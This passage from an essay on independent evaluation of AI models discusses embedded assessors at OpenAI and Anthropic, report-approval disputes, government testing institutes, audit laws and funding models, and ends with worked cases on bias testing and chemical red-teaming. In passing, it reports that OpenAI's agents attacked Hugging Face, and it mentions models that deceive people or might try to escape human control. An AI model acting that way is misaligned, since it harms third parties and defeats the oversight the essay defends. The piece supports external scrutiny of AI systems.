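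Mowshowitz is pleased that the programme exists but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees that it falls short, and says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

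Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, and argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI dictate different terms to each assessor. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses.) But the pilots are much better than what OpenAI offered after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit were then given two days on site, later extended to six, for a total of at most 18 person-days. Apollo's six people will have about 500 if they all work full-time for four months.

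Access to employees is useful only if they feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but one of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

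#### Why the companies keep control

Anthropic and OpenAI have understandable reasons to be cautious. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the negotiations said the companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed measures including having employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator from working at two developers at once. Some information could also help people misuse a model.

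No contract can completely separate trade secrets from evidence of danger, because the same fact can be both. For example, the details of a training run might help a competitor copy a model and might also explain why the model deceives people.

These reasons support redacting particular facts. The AI Evaluator Forum letter also allows such redactions, provided they are temporary and protect only things like intellectual property, privacy and public safety. The reasons are weaker grounds for letting a company approve a whole report. Two of Reuters's sources said both companies were still seeking that right on 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its discussions, though it does reserve the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full texts.

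Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports. The company admits the comparison isn't perfect. An AI developer can still choose its evaluators and ask them to leave, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

#### Standards for independence

The closest thing to a standard is AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its OpenAI pilot. AEF-1 is voluntary, and even its supporters in the open letter say far more work is needed.

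A standard for independence also wouldn't settle what evaluators should check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with agreed rules, but there is no agreed method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Evaluators have to rely on judgement, which outsiders can assess only if they see the evidence, so heavy redaction is a bigger problem than it would be in a mature field.

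Most academics couldn't do embedded work alongside a teaching job. Someone who takes leave to join one of these teams should ask what obligations would apply afterwards, since OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

### Government institutes and audit laws

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test models before release. They choose their own staff, and taxpayers fund their work. They can use classified knowledge about weapons, which few universities have.

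Government testing bodies still depend on companies' consent for access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with both bodies as voluntary, so a company could in principle withdraw. Governments also change their testing priorities, and the US body was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. An academic on secondment may face government secrecy in place of a company's, and getting security clearance can take longer than the test.

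Outsiders would be in a stronger position if the law required companies to be audited. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 also calls for outside auditors or evaluators, but it is voluntary.

A compulsory audit can still lack independence. If the developer can choose its auditor and pay for the result, the arrangement resembles the one under which Gujarat's auditors wrote many false reports. A registry can help keep out unqualified people, but a qualified auditor may still want the developer to hire them again.

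### Testers paid from a shared fund

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself considers pooled or government funding a better system than paying its evaluators directly.

Developers could, for example, each pay into a shared fund according to their size. The fund would keep a list of qualified testers, assign them to models and pay them a flat fee. A developer could object to a tester for a stated reason, such as a job with a competitor, but couldn't pick the replacement. The fund's contract would set the same publication terms for everyone.

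Individual testers would be cheap. Paying 25 academics $100 an hour for 40 hours each would cost $100,000. Anthropic alone expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years on evaluation with Accenture, and $100,000 is 0.05 percent of the yearly average of $200 million. Whole organisations with engineers and secure offices cost far more. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model.

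A fund has its own problems. Developers might insist on seats on its board, and testers might then try to please the board. Vetting and assigning testers takes time, which is difficult if the developer allows only a week for testing. There may also be too few experts. If only ten people can properly judge a model's advice on nerve agents, and six of them have worked for the developer, an impartial lottery would have only four others to choose from.

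No general fund of this kind is firmly established yet. An academic can get part of the benefit now by having a foundation or research council pay for her time, so that the developer provides only access.

### Two worked choices

#### Bias in a released image model

Suppose a sociologist wants to know whether a popular image generator still draws mostly men when someone asks for a doctor. She needs nothing from the developer, so she should test the public product independently.

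She would first read the terms of service with someone from her university's legal office. If the company has a safe harbour, she should check whether it covers bias research or only security flaws. Requesting pictures of doctors is unlikely to get her account suspended. If she also plans to request degrading pictures of particular groups, she should describe the study to the company and ask for written permission, but she doesn't have to let the company choose the prompts.

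She could write 50 prompts in advance and run each one 20 times, for 1,000 pictures. Even at 20 cents a picture, that costs $200, so accepting free credits wouldn't be worth having to declare another competing interest. Her estimate of the share of men would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for the whole set of prompts, but about 22 points for a single prompt. If she mainly cares about doctors, she should run that prompt 400 times to reduce its margin to about 5 points.

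Before publishing, she could send the developer a draft and allow two weeks for factual corrections. She would still not know whether the training data or a hidden rewriting of her prompts caused the bias. A company employee might be willing to tell her, and she could then decide whether the explanation is worth signing an NDA. I would be reluctant to sign one for this study, because it could cast doubt on her freedom to publish results she already has.

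#### Chemical risk in an unreleased model

The choice is different for a chemist whom a developer asks to test an unreleased model. If she waits for the public version, she could find a serious danger only after a million people have the model. The public version's filters would also hide much of what she needs to see. For this kind of work, OpenAI has given biology experts a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests and which no university can buy.

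She should therefore accept less independence in exchange for access, and try to get whatever else she needs from someone other than the developer. She could start by asking whether a government institute or a non-profit assessor is already testing the model, and whether she could join its team. Either could pay her and handle dangerous findings securely. She would probably still face restrictions on publishing, as SecureBio does at Anthropic.

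If neither has room for her, consulting directly for the developer is a defensible choice. She could ask her university or a foundation to pay for her time, or take a flat fee and declare it. Before she starts, she should ask her university whether any weapons or export laws apply. She should test both the helpful-only version of the model and a version close to release.

An academic red-teamer can readily agree not to publish a synthesis route, since she has no good reason to publish one. She should insist on the right to state how long she tested, which versions she used, how serious she thought the risk was, and whether she advised the company to delay the release. The developer might reasonably ask her to wait until it has fixed the problem before publishing.

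The company may refuse even that. She could still take the job, because a private warning might prevent harm. But the company should then agree in writing not to present her work as an independent assessment. If it wants to use her name while keeping her conclusion secret, she should turn the job down.
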